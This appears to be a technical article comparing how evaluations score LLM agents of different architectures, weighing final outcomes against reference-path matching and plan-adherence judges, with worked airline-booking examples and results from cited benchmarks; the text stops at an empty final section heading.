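# Comparing LLM agents of different architectures by what they achieve, not by their reasoning traces

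## What an agent evaluation measures

An LLM agent is a large language model working inside a program that lets it act. The model only produces text. The program turns some of that text into actions, such as a web search, a database query or an edit to a file, and feeds the results back so that the model can choose what to do next. Companies use agents to fix software, serve customers and gather research. Some agents take one step at a time, some write out a plan first, some act by writing code, and some combine several models. An agent evaluation gives an agent a job and measures how well the agent does it.

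Agents of different designs are harder to compare than two versions of the same agent because they leave different kinds of records of their work. One agent might write a paragraph of reasoning before every action, while another writes twenty lines of code and prints a number. A score that depends on these records can favour a design because of the form its records take. Evaluators can instead score what each agent has achieved by the time it stops, but they must define carefully what counts as the achievement.

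### The parts of an evaluation

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, provides a useful vocabulary. A *task* is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A *run*, or trial, is one attempt at a task, and evaluators usually make several because a model's output varies between attempts. The *environment* is what the agent acts on, such as a code repository or a company's database. The *trace*, also called a transcript or trajectory, is the full record of a run, including the tool calls, their results, the messages, and any *reasoning text* in which the model writes out its thinking. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the run ends or, if the task was to write something, the finished product. A *grader* is the program, model or person that scores a run.

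Anthropic illustrates the gap between trace and outcome with a flight-booking agent. The agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An agent can also make the booking and then crash before reporting it. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records separately whether a run ended normally and whether it solved the task, because a run can finish cleanly without solving the task or earn credit despite ending abnormally.

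A widely used benchmark shows the parts in place. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a simulated customer-service desk. Its airline version has a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and 13 tools, six of which can change the data. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent never sees. When the conversation ends, the grader makes two checks. It compares the final database with the one correct final state, and it looks in the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed, such as the size of a refund. The score is the product of the two results,

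r = r_action × r_output,

where each factor is 0 or 1, so failing either check fails the run. The agent may look up records in any order and word its messages as it likes. Yao and colleagues concede that a score of 1 does not prove good conduct: an agent could process a return without first getting the confirmation that the shop's policy demands.

The program around the model is called the *harness*, or scaffold. According to *When Agents Fail*, a harness converts raw feedback into something the model can read, selects what goes into each prompt, and controls the loop, including retries and the decision to stop. It also turns the model's proposals into real operations, saves memory and files, and enforces permissions and budgets. Zhang and colleagues write the resulting agent as H[M], a harness H applied to a model M, and they place the environment and the criteria for success outside H.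 Many harnesses include a step in which the model checks its own work. Because the criteria for success are outside H, the result of that check is part of the trace, not the score.

An *architecture* is the way a harness organises the work. Two harnesses can share an architecture and still differ in their prompts, tools and memory.

### Four architectures on one task

In an invented example modeled on τ-bench, a customer holds reservation R17, a $180 ticket from Boston to Denver on 12 May. The customer wants to switch to the cheapest direct flight on 13 or 14 May and to know the difference in fare. The database lists flight 305 on the 13th at $240 and flight 214 on the 14th at $218. The agent has one tool each for reading a reservation, listing the direct flights on a given date, and changing a reservation. A successful run ends with R17 on flight 214 and a message to the customer that contains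 the figure $38.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the oldest of the four designs, a loop in which the model writes a thought, calls a tool, reads the result, and starts again. On the airline task, the model would note that it needs the current booking and read R17, then note that it should check the 13th and list those flights, and so on through four tool calls and a reply. Formally, ReAct enlarges the agent's set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. A thought is an action from L that changes nothing in the environment and returns no observation; it only joins the context that the model reads at the next step. Thoughts can still help, but only through the tool calls that follow them. On Fever, a fact-checking benchmark, the full loop reached 60.9% accuracy, against 58.9% for the same loop without thoughts.

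A plan-first agent does its thinking before it has seen any result. In the version that Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) describe in *ReWOO*, a Planner writes the entire plan with placeholders for results that do not exist yet, a Worker runs the tools and fills the placeholders in, and a Solver reads everything and writes the answer. For the airline task the plan might have five lines:

1. Read R17 and store the result as #E1.
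2. List the flights on 13 May, using the route in #E1, and store them as #E2.
3. List the flights on 14 May in the same way and store them as #E3.
4. Ask a separate model call to pick the cheapest flight in #E2 and #E3, and store it as #E4.
5. Change R17 to the flight in #E4.

This plan does not include Flight 214 because nobody has looked it up yet. A grader that checks for the agent's comments on each search result will find none, even though the run succeeds.

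This design is meant to reduce the number of input tokens (words or pieces of words) the model has to process. A ReAct harness sends the whole history back to the model at every step. If the fixed part of the prompt has length p and each step adds s, then k steps need roughly kp + s·k(k−1)/2 input tokens, while the plan-first version needs about 2p + ks. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, Xu and colleagues measured an average of 9,795 tokens for ReAct and 1,986 for ReWOO, at similar accuracy. They also report averages of 4.97 steps for ReAct and 4.45 for ReWOO, but these count different things, since a ReAct step is a thought and a ReWOO step is a line of the plan, with one more added for the Solver.

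The length of a plan does not always match the number of tool calls. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) works through a request for three weather forecasts, one for Paris on a Monday and the others for Nice on the same Monday and the next day. The request takes seven tool calls, but the planner, which tracks whether coordinates are available but not for which city, writes a plan of five actions. The agent adds a second city lookup and a second date lookup as it carries out the plan.

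The third design replaces single tool calls with programs. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes CodeAct, in which every action is a Python program that can contain loops, conditions and several tool calls. A short program can read R17, loop over the two dates, take the minimum fare, change the reservation and print the difference. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, a 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 74.4% with code and 53.7% with actions written as text, averaging 5.5 and 7.7 turns respectively. An evaluator's view of this work depends on where it is logged. On the airline task, a log of the model's messages would show a single action, while a log kept at the database would show four operations.

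A team of agents could do the rebooking, though the task is too small to justify one. *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes an Anthropic system in which a lead agent divides up the work and starts subagents, each with its own context, which search in parallel and send back condensed findings. Here the lead would read R17, have one subagent search each date, compare the two fares and change the booking. The run leaves three records, one for each agent, and the messages between the agents. The lead never sees most of what its subagents wrote. Anthropic points out that such systems can take quite different valid paths from the same starting point, and that one agent might search three sources and another ten.

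| Architecture | What the trace holds | Where the fare comparison appears | R17 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct loop | Five thoughts, four tool calls and their results, a reply | In a thought | Flight 214 |
| Plan first | A five-line plan, five results, a reply | In the output of a separate model call | Flight 214 |
| Code | One program, one printed line, a reply | In a line of Python | Flight 214 |
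| Team | Three records and the messages between them | In the lead agent's text, after two reports | Flight 214 |

A trace may omit some of an agent's reasoning. OpenAI explains in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that its models think in private messages before they reply or call a tool. ARC Prize, the organisation behind a series of reasoning benchmarks, tested one of these models with two harnesses for *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. One harness carried the model's reasoning from each request to the next in a form that the testers could not read. Two agents with the same kind of loop can therefore differ in how much of their reasoning a grader can see.

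### Which model, which architecture, which system

A score from any of these runs depends on both the model and the harness, but published results often credit it to the model alone. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) observes that people read the same score in three ways: as a property of the model, as a sign of the field's progress on a benchmark, and as a property of the agent that someone might deploy. It argues that only the last reading is well defined.

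Which model scores higher can depend on the harness. Suppose model A solves 60% of tasks in a ReAct loop and 50% in a plan-first harness, while model B solves 50% and 65%. A leaderboard that lists A with the loop and B with the planner puts B ahead by five points, but when both models use the loop, A leads by ten. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction. Zhang and colleagues split the variation in scores into parts due to models, harnesses and particular pairings of the two. They suggest that the pairing effect may arise because a harness with a self-checking step helps an overconfident model more than a cautious one. Interactions also occur in practice. *When Agents Fail* crossed four harnesses with several models and found that the ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark.

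To find out which *model* is better, an evaluator keeps the harness fixed and changes only the model. The resulting ranking is sound for that harness but may not hold for another. Because all the runs share one architecture, a measure that fits only that architecture can be good enough, although models may still differ in how much they write down. The evaluator needs a more general measure when repeating the comparison under harnesses of other designs.

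To find out which architecture is better, an evaluator keeps the model, tools, prompts and budget the same and changes how the harness organises the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare a single agent with four team designs across six benchmarks. The teams' results ranged from 80.8% better than the single agent's on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, to 70% worse on a planning task whose steps depend on one another. Probably no architecture is best for every kind of task. Comparing finished products does not show which architecture is better, because the products differ in much more than architecture. *When Agents Fail* kept each harness's own prompts and loop, so Zhang and colleagues say they are comparing complete systems.

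A buyer wants to know which *complete system* is better. For that comparison, the evaluator fixes only the tasks and the limits, and each supplier chooses its own model and harness. ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses for this reason. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, while the other lets a model use the memory features its maker designed. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. Both scores are correct, but a researcher comparing models would want the first and a buyer would want the second.

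Comparing architectures or complete systems requires measuring something that every architecture produces. All four airline agents leave a reservation in the database and a message to the customer. Only the first also leaves a chain of alternating thoughts and tool calls, so a score that needs such a chain, or that matches tool calls against a recorded solution, depends partly on the agent's architecture, whatever the agent achieves.

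Debugging a single agent doesn't require a measure that works across architectures. The architecture stays the same from one version to the next, and the trace is usually the best evidence available. When users complained that Anthropic's research agents were "not finding obvious information", the engineers could not tell from the bad results alone whether the cause was a poor query, a poor source or a broken tool. They could diagnose the failures after adding full tracing. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) criticises benchmarks that report only final success for a similar reason: a single pass or fail hides how well the agent chose its tools and reasoned along the way. That criticism is right about diagnosis, but it is a weaker argument for ranking designs by their steps, because a step score that helps a developer find a bad query in a ReAct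 loop may not apply to a run that consists of one program.

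## Comparing an agent's steps with a reference path

The most direct way to score a trace is to measure how closely its tool calls follow a *reference path*, a sequence of calls saved from an earlier solution. The person who writes the task produces that solution or has a model produce it. Google and LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, both supply graders that do this, and several academic benchmarks use them. But a reference path records only one way of doing a job, and agents with different architectures often do the same job in different ways.

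### The usual metrics

Write the reference path as R = (r₁, …, rₘ) and the agent's calls as P = (p₁, …, pₙ). Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines three all-or-nothing scores:

- *Exact match* is 1 if P and R are identical, so that n = m and pᵢ = rᵢ for every i.
- *In-order match* is 1 if P contains every call in R in the same order. Extra calls do not matter.
- *Any-order match* is 1 if P contains every call in R in any order. Again, extra calls do not matter.

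Precision and recall give partial credit. If k calls match, then

precision = k / n and recall = k / m.

Precision falls when the agent makes calls that are not in the reference, and recall falls when it leaves reference calls out. Many papers combine the two in an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Graders differ in how they count k. Google Cloud counts the agent's calls that also appear in the reference, so an agent that reads the same booking four times, when the reference reads it once, still has a precision of 1. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating models and agents, pairs the agent's calls one-to-one with reference calls, matching as many as possible. The same agent would have a precision of 1/4.

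*Position-by-position adherence* lays the two lists side by side and counts the places where they agree:

adherence = (number of positions i where pᵢ = rᵢ) / n.

Dividing by n, the number of calls the agent made, has an odd effect: an agent that makes the first call correctly and then gives up scores 1. Dividing by m would fix that, but one extra call at the start would still push every later call out of position. (Some evaluators instead compare a run with the plan that the agent itself declared, as in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026).)

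All these metrics need a rule for when two calls count as equal. AuditKIT offers three: the tool names match; the names match and the agent's call includes every argument in the reference; or the names and all the arguments match. The choice matters because matching on names alone would count a flight search for the wrong day as equal to the reference search.

### Four agents and one booking

In an invented task, a customer gives an airline a booking number, a route and a new date, and asks to move to the cheapest flight on that date. The task's author recorded the reference path get_user, get_booking, search_flights, update_booking.

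Agent A makes those four calls. Agent B searches for flights first, since the customer's message already contains the route and the date, then reads the booking and changes it. It never looks up the customer's profile. Agent C writes a program that does everything and submits it in one run_code call. A, B and C leave the same correct booking. Agent D makes the four recorded calls in order but searches the wrong date and moves the customer to a flight on the wrong day.

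| | A | B | C | D, comparing names only | D, comparing arguments too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| In-order match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Any-order match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Recall | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Position-by-position adherence | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Correct booking? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Agent B fails the three all-or-nothing scores because it skipped a lookup that it did not need. Its adherence is 1/3 only because get_booking happens to come second in both lists. Agent C gets 0 on every score because run_code does not appear in the reference.

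Agent D beats both of them when the grader compares only names. When the grader also compares arguments, D loses credit for the search and the update, which contain its mistake, but keeps credit for its two correct lookups. It still beats C on every partial-credit score and B on adherence. The stricter check lowers D's score, but it doesn't raise the scores of the agents that succeeded where D failed.

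An evaluator can help C by recording calls at the airline's server instead of in the agent's messages. If C's program made the four calls in the recorded order, C would score 1 on every metric. If the program ran one extra search, exact match would drop back to 0 and precision would fall to 4/5. Agent B's scores would not change.

### What TRAJECT-Bench measures

He, Dai and colleagues (2025) built *TRAJECT-Bench*, a test based on reference paths, with 1,228 tools and 5,670 requests in ten areas such as travel, finance and music. For the paths, a language model proposed sets of independent calls, and the researchers manually designed chains in which one tool's output supplies the next tool's input. A model then wrote requests to fit each path. Each independent set has a simple request that states what the user needs and a hard one that only implies it, for example by asking for hotels with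 a "good record" instead of hotels sorted by review score.

The benchmark reports five main scores. Exact match compares tool names and ignores arguments, so Agent D would pass. Inclusion is recall, the share of reference tools that the agent called. Usage checks the arguments. An LLM judge rates how well the path could satisfy the request. Another judgment, called accuracy, compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer.

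He and colleagues also removed tools that did the same job as another, such as rival flight-search services, to make the expected path unambiguous. This means the grader wrongly rejects fewer good runs. It also removes some of the choices on which two architectures might differ, so the results are less informative about settings where several tools would work.

Even with these precautions, path scores often don't reflect whether the answer is right. On the hard requests, GPT-5-mini matched the reference path exactly 15.5% of the time and gave the right answer 38.0% of the time, so at least 59% of its right answers came from runs that didn't match the path exactly. Gemini-2.5-flash had a higher exact-match rate than GPT-5-mini, at 21.6%, but a lower accuracy, at 26.3%, so an evaluator would pick a different model depending on which score they used.

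He and colleagues also changed the architecture, running Claude models with and without a ReAct loop. With Claude-4 on the hard requests, the loop raised exact match with the reference path from 44.5% to 46.3% but lowered answer accuracy from 51.7% to 41.8%. They conclude that ReAct consistently improves tool use, which fits the path scores better than the answer scores. Both scores rose on the simple requests, and with the weaker Claude-3.7 both rose on the hard requests too. But even one reversal this large makes it risky to substitute a path score for the result when the architecture changes.

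A later paper, *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found another reversal on the same benchmark. It compared twelve methods of choosing tools by tool F1 and the share of tasks solved. The two measures usually rose together, and the paper's own method came first on both. But with the model Llama3.1-8B, the method ToolLLM followed the reference more closely than IPR and solved fewer tasks. ToolLLM, which searches through a tree of possible calls, had an F1 of 54.7 and solved 32.0% of the tasks. IPR, which trains a model with rewards for individual steps, had an F1 of 43.5 and solved 38.2%. GPT-4o judged success by reading each run, so the success figures may also contain errors.

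### What GeoPlan-bench can say about architecture

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GeoPlan-bench, a set of 1,244 satellite image analysis tasks, to compare architectures directly in *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism*. They criticised an earlier benchmark, ThinkGeo, because its scoring depended on a ReAct agent's step-by-step trace. They wanted a measure that suited any design, so they scored only the list of tools in each agent's plan.

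An LLM first picks out the essential tools in the reference path, K_R, and in the agent's plan, K_P. Then

key-tool recall = |K_R ∩ P| / |K_R| and key-tool precision = |K_P ∩ R| / |K_P|.

A separate score compares the agent's sequence of steps with the reference. Each insertion, deletion or substitution carries a penalty, and D is the lowest total penalty for turning the agent's plan into the reference. Path similarity is 1 − D / D_max, where D_max is a scaling constant. The penalty for inserting or deleting a tool is larger if many other tools depend on it. The penalty for substituting one tool for another is 1 minus the similarity of their descriptions, so choosing a near-equivalent lowers the score only slightly.

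Li, Wang and colleagues gave every architecture the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and the same tools. These are some of the averages over 996 tasks:

| Architecture | Key-tool recall | Key-tool precision | Key-tool F1 | Path similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Plan-and-Execute | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| AFlow | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| EarthAgent | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

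Plan-and-Execute named slightly more of the key tools than ReAct did, and the two came equally close to the reference sequence. An LLM judge that compared plans in pairs also rated them similarly. Plan-and-Execute's Elo rating was 11 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 52% of head-to-head comparisons.

Because the model and tools were the same, these differences reflect the harnesses, but they are differences only in plans. The experiment never ran the tools, so it cannot show which agent would have produced a correct map or flood report. This probably puts ReAct at a greater disadvantage, since it is designed to read each result before choosing the next step. The experiment also would not penalize a plan-first agent for being unable to correct a bad assumption.

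The way the team made the references may also favor EarthAgent, the team's own system and the overall winner. An LLM drew a graph of which tools depend on which, the team extracted paths from the graph, and an LLM then wrote a question to fit each path. Every question therefore has a known solution, but it may have others. EarthAgent arranges its sub-agents in layers based on the same kind of graph. Its lead may come partly from better planning and partly from listing tools in the order the references use, and these scores cannot separate the two.

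Two further results add to that doubt, since a plan can evidently resemble the reference without containing what the task needs. AFlow, which builds a workflow automatically, learned from 248 of the benchmark's tasks and was tested on the rest. It equalled EarthAgent's path similarity while naming only 39% of the key tools. Li, Wang and colleagues describe its plans as plausible in structure but incomplete. When they removed the layers from EarthAgent in a test on 70 tasks, key-tool F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.39, but path similarity only from 0.66 to 0.63.

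### When path matching is the right tool

Path scores help diagnose failures. He et al. used theirs to sort failures into types, each of which suggests a different remedy. Some models confused similar tools, such as the search functions of two music services. Others chose a tool from its description without checking whether they could supply its arguments. Some made needless calls, such as fetching every airport code in the world to answer a question about Zurich.

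LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* recommends path matching for well-defined workflows because it is fast, gives the same result every time and needs no further model calls. A developer can therefore run it after every change. *Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), suggests it for regression testing, which checks that an update has not changed behaviour that used to work. In regression testing, the reference path usually comes from the same agent, so differences between architectures are not a problem.

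In some jobs, following the procedure matters as well as getting the right result. LangChain gives the example of an agent that must look up a policy before it authorises an action. *Beyond State Machines* (2026) studies agents that carry out procedures on computer networks, where each procedure is defined as an ordered sequence of tool calls. An agent that does the steps in another order has not followed the procedure, even if the network ends up in the right state. Similarly, if get_user were a compulsory identity check in the airline task, agent B should fail. Agent C might deserve to pass, but the grader would have to look inside the program to find out. Even when the procedure matters, a grader should normally test only the required steps and their order, since exact match also fails an agent for a harmless extra lookup.

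He and colleagues offer another reason to look at paths: a model can call the wrong tools and still answer correctly from memory. Grading answers alone misses this, but evaluators can catch it without a reference path. *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains agents to make several calls at once, uses an LLM judge to check whether the tool results contain enough evidence for the parts of the task that need outside data. An agent can pass that check by any route that finds the evidence.

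Reference paths also help in training. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models both for matching the reference calls and for reaching the right final database state. Weighting the two equally gave the best accuracy on BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark, at 41.38%, and using either alone did worse. Partial credit for a correct lookup lets a training algorithm learn from a run that fails overall. ParaAgent uses recall of reference tools for the same purpose, but warns that recall measures neither the precision of the calls nor whether the task was completed. A measure that is useful in training may therefore be a poor way to rank finished agents.

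### What the usual repairs leave behind

Most researchers in this area know that a task can have several good solutions. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DynSTEER*, object that matching against a single path penalises legitimate strategies, and Xu and colleagues note that agents can often make independent read-only calls in any order. The proposed fixes help, but each still disadvantages some designs or misses some failures.

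AuditKIT lets a task's author list several valid routes and scores each run against the route that fits it best. Adding B's three calls to the airline task would give both A and B full marks, but C would still score 0 unless the author had also listed a route that uses run_code. Listing every route soon becomes impractical, because five independent lookups can be made in 120 orders. AuditKIT's documentation calls the resulting score optimistic, since the grader chooses the route after seeing the run, and says that the score is not independent evidence of success.

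*AgentLens* (2026) takes its reference routes from successful runs instead of an author's imagination. For each software task, it merges at least two such runs into a graph that branches where they diverge, always leaving out the run it is about to score. It also treats equivalent terminal commands, and tools that differ only in name, as the same step. The graph handles much more variety than a single path, but it contains only routes that agents have already taken. If every run in the graph came from a ReAct loop, a good plan-first or code-writing agent might look like an outlier. To compare architectures with this method, an evaluator would need successful runs from each of them, and a new architecture has none at first.

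DynSTEER has an LLM write several plans before the agent starts and keeps the steps that appear in a majority of the valid ones. The resulting graph of required steps, or milestones, allows more freedom than a fixed sequence, but the majority vote favours the common approach. If three of five valid plans for the airline task included get_user, that lookup would become a milestone and B would miss it. Each milestone must also name an available tool, which suits an agent that calls tools one at a time better than one that does everything in a program. Shi and colleagues tested the method with four models, all running in a ReAct loop, so their results show that it can distinguish between models but don't establish whether it scores different architectures fairly.

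Looser matching that ignores the order of calls would pass an agent that made all four airline calls in a different sequence, but not B, which made only three. LangChain's *subset* mode passes B because it requires only that the agent call nothing outside the reference, but it would also pass a run that reads the booking and stops. The opposite mode, *superset*, requires every reference call and allows extras, so it would pass an agent that changed the booking correctly and then cancelled it.

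D passes if the grader compares only names. Edit distance gives partial credit, but not necessarily to the right agent. If the score is 1 minus the number of edits divided by the length of the longer path, B scores 1/2 and C scores 0, while D scores 1 if the grader compares only names and 1/2 if it also compares arguments. So as the grader loosens its rules step by step, C passes only well after agents that failed.

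How an agent groups its calls can also affect the result. LangChain's *strict* mode requires the same messages in the same order, though their wording may differ, so an agent that puts two searches in one message can fail against a reference that puts them in separate messages. AuditKIT scores grouping separately, and its documentation warns that making independent calls one after another can be correct.

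**An LLM judge** can in principle recognise a good route that nobody listed, but much depends on its instructions. *ToolLIFT* (2026) instructs its judge to consider first whether the agent's calls could accomplish the user's task, then to find a call with the same tool name for every call in the reference, ignoring extra calls. Under that rule the judge would reject B and C, much as any-order matching does. An evaluator could instead tell the judge that other routes may be just as valid as the reference. The judge could then accept B, but it would still have to work out from the trace whether an unfamiliar route succeeded. It may more readily credit a clear series of tool calls than a long program with one line of output.

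Removing the reference path may not remove its influence on the ranking. TRAJECT-Bench includes a judge, meant for cases with no reference, that rates whether a path could satisfy the request and can therefore credit routes other than the expected one. He et al. found that the judge's ratings closely followed exact match with the reference and took this as a sign that the judge worked well. On the hard requests, though, both measures ranked Gemini-2.5-flash above GPT-5-mini (the judge's ratings were 2.34 and 1.70), although GPT-5-mini gave the right answer far more often.

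## Scoring an agent by its own plan and reasoning text

An evaluator can score an agent against its own writing instead of a reference path, by checking whether the agent carried out the plan it announced or whether its reasoning text supports what it did. This leaves the agent free to choose its own route, but the score then depends on how much the agent writes down and in what form, and both vary with the architecture.

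### How a judge scores plan adherence

*Plan adherence* is how closely an agent follows its plan. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes it among the seven measures of its Goal-Plan-Action (GPA) framework. Each measure is designed for its own LLM judge, and none of the judges needs a reference path. Goal fulfillment concerns the result, plan quality and tool selection concern the plan, and plan adherence and tool calling concern the actions. Logical consistency and execution efficiency cover the whole run.

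The adherence judge receives the entire trace. Its instructions, which Jia and colleagues print in full, amount to this procedure:

1. Find the sections labelled as a plan. The first is the initial plan, and any later one is a replan.
2. If nothing carries that label, infer the plan from the agent's thinking or its to-do list.
3. If that also fails, report that there is no plan. Never reconstruct one from the actions.
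4. List every deviation from the initial plan up to the first replan, then every deviation from each replan.
5. Give a score from 0 to 3.

To score a 3, an agent must complete every step of its plan, and it may skip, reorder or change a step only if it explicitly gives a reason that points to something external and unforeseen. An agent scores 0 if it largely ignores the plan and makes no real attempt to explain why. The instructions do not distinguish a 1 from a 2. An omitted step always counts against the agent, "regardless of the effect on final output completeness or quality".

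Jia and colleagues tested the judge on 59 runs of Open Deep Research, a system in which a manager agent delegates work to search agents and all of them announce plans. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.917 with a human annotator's. It flagged 58 of the 65 adherence errors that people had found. Only 52% of the errors it flagged were among those people had found, but Jia and colleagues think its true precision is higher because the annotators missed some real errors. They recommend it for debugging, where a person can look at each flag.

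So the judge measures adherence fairly well, at least when plans are clearly labelled. But adherence depends partly on what the agent says about its actions. Suppose two agents in the rebooking task described earlier plan a separate search for each of the two dates, and the first search returns fares for both. Both agents skip the second search. One writes a sentence explaining why, and the other just changes the booking. They make the same tool calls and leave the same reservation, but the agent that explained itself will probably score higher.

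### Agents with no plan, and agents with an easy one

Jia and colleagues applied the adherence judge to only one of their three agents. They did not apply it to a CodeAct agent, which does not put high-level plans in its trace, because "unobservable plans cannot be evaluated". The third agent was Snowflake Intelligence, a commercial data-analysis agent. It may well have planned, but its trace did not include its planning steps at the time, so a judge could not have seen them.

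Leaving out a measure that doesn't apply is sensible in debugging, but in a ranking it leaves a missing score. Filling it with 0 would penalise the agent for its design. Inferring a plan from the agent's thinking, as the procedure allows, would give a ReAct agent a plan it could hardly break, because in each thought the agent states the one action it is about to take. Jia and colleagues suggest that execution efficiency is particularly useful for agents without an explicit plan, but on a three-point scale the efficiency judge matched the human score on only 36% of the Open Deep Research runs, compared with 86% for the adherence judge. Even if both judges were accurate, scoring one agent on adherence and another on efficiency would not rank them.

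Among agents that do declare plans, the vaguest plan is the easiest to keep. "Find the cheapest suitable flight and change the booking" fits any successful run of the rebooking task. A five-line plan that names each search can fail because the agent found a shortcut. If a grader requires the agent to keep the whole plan, and the agent keeps each step independently with probability q, then it keeps an n-step plan with probability

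qⁿ.

With q = 0.9, that is 73% for three steps, 53% for six and 28% for twelve. The agent is equally reliable at each step, but it looks much less reliable when it plans in detail.

Changes of plan can make an agent's score too low or too high. Under the GPA rules, an agent that realises halfway through that its plan was poor has no external event to justify departing from it. If it does something better without saying so, it loses marks that it would have kept by following the poor plan to the end. But an agent that issues a new plan after every step only ever has to keep to one step. The harness may determine how often an agent replans. In Open Deep Research, for example, each search agent makes a new plan after at most four tool calls.

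### When departing from a plan is good judgment

A large study of coding agents shows how sensible deviations affect a score. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for fixing software bugs, with four models. The standard plan came from the prompt, not from the agent: explore the code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. Their compliance score is

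compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the run, and order is the share that first appear in the right sequence. Fidelity is the share of phases in the run that were planned. An agent that explores the code and patches it without writing a test scores 2/4, 2/4 and 1, or 0.63 overall. An agent that completes all four phases in order and also runs the project's existing tests scores 1, 1 and 4/5, or 0.93. It loses marks for running those tests, even though Liu and colleagues consider them useful.

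For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, plan compliance was significantly higher in runs that fixed the bug than in runs that failed. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference. For GPT-5 mini, compliance was slightly higher in the failed runs, though that could easily be chance (p = 0.285). Liu and colleagues attribute this to task difficulty. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs, where the description already gave enough information, and followed the plan more closely on hard bugs, which it was more likely to fail to fix.

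The plan did help, since every model fixed fewer bugs when Liu and colleagues removed it from the prompt. But models that complied more did not always benefit more. DeepSeek-R1 had followed the plan least closely, yet it fixed far fewer bugs without the plan. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success of all four models but improved compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. A plan can evidently guide an agent's work even if the agent doesn't follow it step by step.

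Each model also fixed some bugs only when it had no plan. In the cases Liu and colleagues inspected, the agent with the plan wrote a faulty reproduction test and kept trying to pass it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues suspect that models may have remembered some of these fixes from training data, and they see compliance scores as a way to tell reasoning from memory. The concern is reasonable, but skipping a step is weak evidence of memorisation when the bug is simple enough to fix without that step.

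### What happened when agents declared their own plans

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, from September 2026, tests self-declared plans directly. The researchers used three models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They ran them in four environments: ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores; Mind2Web and WebArena, where agents use websites; and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. They compared three arrangements, in most cases with three random seeds:

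- *Flat ReAct*: a ReAct loop with no declared plan.
- *Plan+ReAct*: the model writes a plan, which then sits in the prompt of the same ReAct loop.
- *Routing*: the model chooses one of four kinds of planning, and a program built for that kind carries out the plan.

The four kinds differ in how much can change as the agent works. A *predefined* plan stays fixed, while a *sequential* plan can change after every step. A *hierarchical* plan divides the task into subgoals for separate workers. *Search* produces up to four alternative plans, runs each from a fresh start, and has an LLM judge pick the best run.

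For Plan+ReAct, a rule-based checker compared the agent's actions with the steps of its plan. A run passed if its actions covered every checkable step in the declared order, and extra actions were allowed. If the plan was to take a mug from the countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine, the agent could try the wrong countertop first and still pass.

Most runs failed even this lenient check. Depending on the model, agents kept their plans in 22–27% of runs on ALFWorld, 28–45% on Mind2Web and 12–25% on SWE-bench. The paper's abstract gives 22–45% for the three together, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench. The WebArena figures were generally higher, but they differ between the paper's text and its table.

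Models kept long plans much less often than short ones. On ALFWorld, Gemma kept 92% of its plans with fewer than four steps, 50% of those with four or five, and 5% of those with six or seven. This rate falls faster than qⁿ does for any fixed q, perhaps because models write longer plans for harder tasks.

The kind of plan also affected adherence, enough to reverse a comparison between models. On Mind2Web, Gemma followed a larger share of its sequential plans than DeepSeek-V4 did (69.8% against 56.6%) and a larger share of its hierarchical plans (22.6% against 14.5%), but a smaller share of its plans overall (28.2% against 44.6%). Gemma wrote hierarchical plans, which are hard to adhere to, on about 80% of the tasks, while DeepSeek-V4 wrote them on about 8%. Ranking the two models by overall adherence would mostly reflect which kind of plan each one writes more often.

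People also find it hard to decide whether an agent kept its plan. Two annotators independently checked 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The rule-based checker agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. Jia and colleagues report much closer agreement between judge and human, but their runs had labelled plans, and their second annotator verified the first one's scores instead of scoring the runs independently.

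### Adherence and success side by side

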